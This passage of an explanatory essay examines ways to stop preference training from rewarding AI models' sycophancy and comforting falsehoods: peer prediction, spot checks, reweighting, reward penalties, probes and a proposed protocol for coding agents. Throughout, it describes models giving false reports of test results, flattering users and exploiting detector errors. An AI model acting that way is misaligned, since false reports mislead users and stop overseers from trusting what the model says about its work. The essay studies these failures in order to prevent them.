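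This approach can fail if raters rank reports by cheerfulness, because they can all see which report is more cheerful and can still match one another in the expected pattern. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes the same problem in student grading. Students can judge an essay carefully or, with far less effort, glance at its formatting. If everyone grades the formatting, nobody gains by reading the essay. Gao and colleagues prove that a broad class of payment rules based only on people's reports cannot guarantee that honest, careful reporting is the most rewarding option for everyone.

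As an alternative to peer prediction, Gao and colleagues propose checking a random sample of grades against those of trusted graders and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Grading carefully and honestly can then be a student's best choice whatever the other students do. Spot checks also needed fewer trusted grades than the combinations of checking and peer prediction they analysed. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) puts the two approaches on one scale, where 0 is no better than paying at random and 1 matches a spot-checking scheme with access to every answer. It treats peer prediction as a possible way to save money when expert answers are expensive.

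Peer prediction has had mixed results in experiments with people. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. A company that can run a program's tests has little need for peer prediction. It might be more useful for judging a novel, but raters could also most easily settle on kind answers there, rather than truthful ones.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to AI models instead of human raters. They scored an answer by how much it helped a small model predict other models' answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs ranked by peer prediction then recovered most of the loss, even though the predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters. By contrast, AI judges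 did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

One of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment had instructions to deceive. If all four had learned to give the same comforting falsehood, each one's answer would have helped predict the others. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion.

### Choosing who rates

Shapira's conjecture about prompt authors suggests having someone else judge the answers. How the developer instructs that person may matter too. The workers who rated HH-RLHF had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. A rater who follows that instruction may share the author's wish for reassurance, even with no stake in the outcome.

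Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools of raters and sampling for diversity, because Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement. But diversity may not explain that result, and a varied pool would not offset a wish for good news that nearly everyone shares.

A direct test would randomly assign the same pairs to three groups: the people who wrote the prompts, independent raters, and independent raters told to imagine they had written the prompts. If independent raters chose fewer comforting falsehoods without that instruction than with it, changing the instruction would be an easy remedy. Independent raters would still need relevant knowledge. For a test report, a programmer with access to the log is probably better than a large, diverse group without it.

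### Rebalancing the comparisons

A developer who can't collect new ratings can change how much the existing ones count. In the earlier example, users were right 80% of the time and raters picked the accurate answer 75% of the time, so agreement won 65% of comparisons. Counting each comparison with a mistaken user four times gives mistaken and correct users equal weight. Agreement then wins 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%, so a reward model gains nothing by simply favouring agreement.

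Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose this kind of reweighting but did not test it. Reweighting would not correct ratings that are themselves biased. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time when the user is wrong, they would still choose it 65% of the time after rebalancing. The developer must also know which claims are valid, which is hard when the claim is a user's account of a quarrel.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested a related method, which adds new comparisons to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, added the fault to the losing answer and kept the same winner. Training reward models on these pairs reduced their disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across five faults, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

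For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original reward models already favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. To avoid the same mistake with comfort, a developer could add pairs in which an unpleasant truth beats a pleasant falsehood and an equal number in which a pleasant truth beats a false alarm.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

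Shapira and colleagues derived a correction that leaves the ratings alone. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses it:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average training weights of endorsing answers and correcting answers. In the ideal theory, this penalty stops training from increasing the share of endorsing answers while changing the trained model as little as possible.

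If comforting falsehoods, instead of endorsements, have a constant lead of 0.22, preventing training from amplifying them requires a penalty of 0.22 at any β. The penalty does not make the model more honest than it was at the start. If 20% of the starting model's reports were false, 20% would still be false after training.

When scores vary, the penalty has to rise with the optimisation pressure, β. Suppose honest reports all score 0, while one falsehood in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0. The required penalty is 0.16 at β = 1 but 0.77 at β = 10, because strong optimisation concentrates on the few high-scoring falsehoods. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of resources, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It controls only the average, so falsehoods could still increase on some prompts. They did not test either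 version in training.

The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise a false endorsement. Papadatos and Freedman built theirs from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on labelled examples to give each answer a sycophancy score, S, and then used:

new reward = original reward − λS

To set λ, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each poem in a separate sample and measured how much the original reward and the sycophancy score S varied. They chose λ so that λS varied 75% as much as the original reward. If the reward had a standard deviation of 1 and S had a standard deviation of 2, λ would be 0.375. This penalty reversed the rise in sycophancy under best-of-N, but they did not test it in reinforcement learning, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

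Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make errors that training can exploit. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are false, and a detector catches 19 of them. A large penalty eliminates those 19. If the remaining falsehood has a lead of 0.22, then at β = 10 its share grows from 1% to about 10% of reports, and the detector flags none of them.

A probe trained to recognise flattery may not react at all to a false report of test results. If a detector can determine whether the tests passed, most of the problem is already solved, because the developer can reward accurate reports directly.

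### Replacing ratings with facts or rules

The developer of a coding agent can run the tests on a separate machine and compare the results with the agent's report. The developer needs to reward both working code and a report that matches the results, because rewarding only the code leaves the report ungraded, and rewarding only the report might produce an agent that fails and honestly says so. If two tests fail, a report of two failures should earn full marks for honesty. The agent could still mislead by leaving out facts that the comparison does not cover, so the developer has to decide what every report must include.

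Where no program can check the answer, a developer can give an AI judge written rules. Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support such alternatives, because the bias they describe comes from human preferences. But this can replace the raters' preferences with the judge's, and a rubric for supportiveness can penalise necessary corrections. It would be safer to write a specific rule, such as "a false statement about the outcome loses, whatever its tone," and run the crossed audit on the judge. Unlike human raters, an AI can judge thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

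### When the correction goes too far

Too large a penalty on pleasant reports can also make a true one score below a false unpleasant one. In the middle row of the audit table, the pleasant report leads by 0.97 when true and 0.22 when false. Subtracting 0.6 from every pleasant report changes these leads to 0.37 and −0.38, so the true report scores higher in both cases. Subtracting 1.2 changes them to −0.23 and −0.98, so training would favour "two tests fail" even after a successful repair. A developer who counted only comforting falsehoods would see the second penalty as an improvement.

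Research on sycophancy has found a similar problem, with stubbornness instead of gloom. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how often small open models abandoned a right answer under pressure and corrected a wrong one when given evidence. They then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's rate of giving in fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50. Training on both goals together helped, but failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

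Larger models that defer less to users can also defer less to credible sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to defer to reliable sources. In open models, disabling a small set of weights that supported deference weakened both sycophancy and deference to reliable sources, so the two seem to share some mechanisms.

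The conflict may not be inevitable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained with its method to reason about their uncertainty accepted 65% to 80% of these correct suggestions, while also resisting false ones well. Tests of comforting falsehoods likewise need to count both false alarms and false hope.

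### A combined protocol

For the coding agent, these parts could form one procedure:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the crossed audit twice, with the test results hidden and then shown | Proposed, though researchers have used matched rewrites to study other biases |
| 2. Give pairs to independent programmers who can read a log that the agent cannot edit | Experiments support giving raters evidence, but the benefit of independence is untested |
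| 3. Ask whether each report is true, then which is better, and send "cannot tell" answers to experts | Indirect evidence for the order of questions |
| 4. Plant reports with known answers and pay for accuracy on them | Tested on factual labels and news, with limited effects on sincere false beliefs |
| 5. Balance true and false good news in the preference data | Proposed, and a related method overcorrected for sycophancy |
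| 6. Reward working code and truthful reports separately | Developers already reward code that passes tests, but the separate reward for reports is a proposal |
| 7. Audit the trained agent's reports for both false hope and false alarms | Proposed, following two-sided tests of sycophancy |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the steps may interact. For example, raters who know that some reports are planted may become suspicious of all good news and score true reports lower too. A developer could check for such effects by introducing one step at a time and repeating the audit after each.

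The procedure is harder to apply to a novelist's chapter, because there is no log to check. The developer could ask several experienced editors to judge each chapter independently, without telling them who wrote it, and plant only the chapters on which they clearly agree. For the rest, "cannot tell" may be the most accurate rating.
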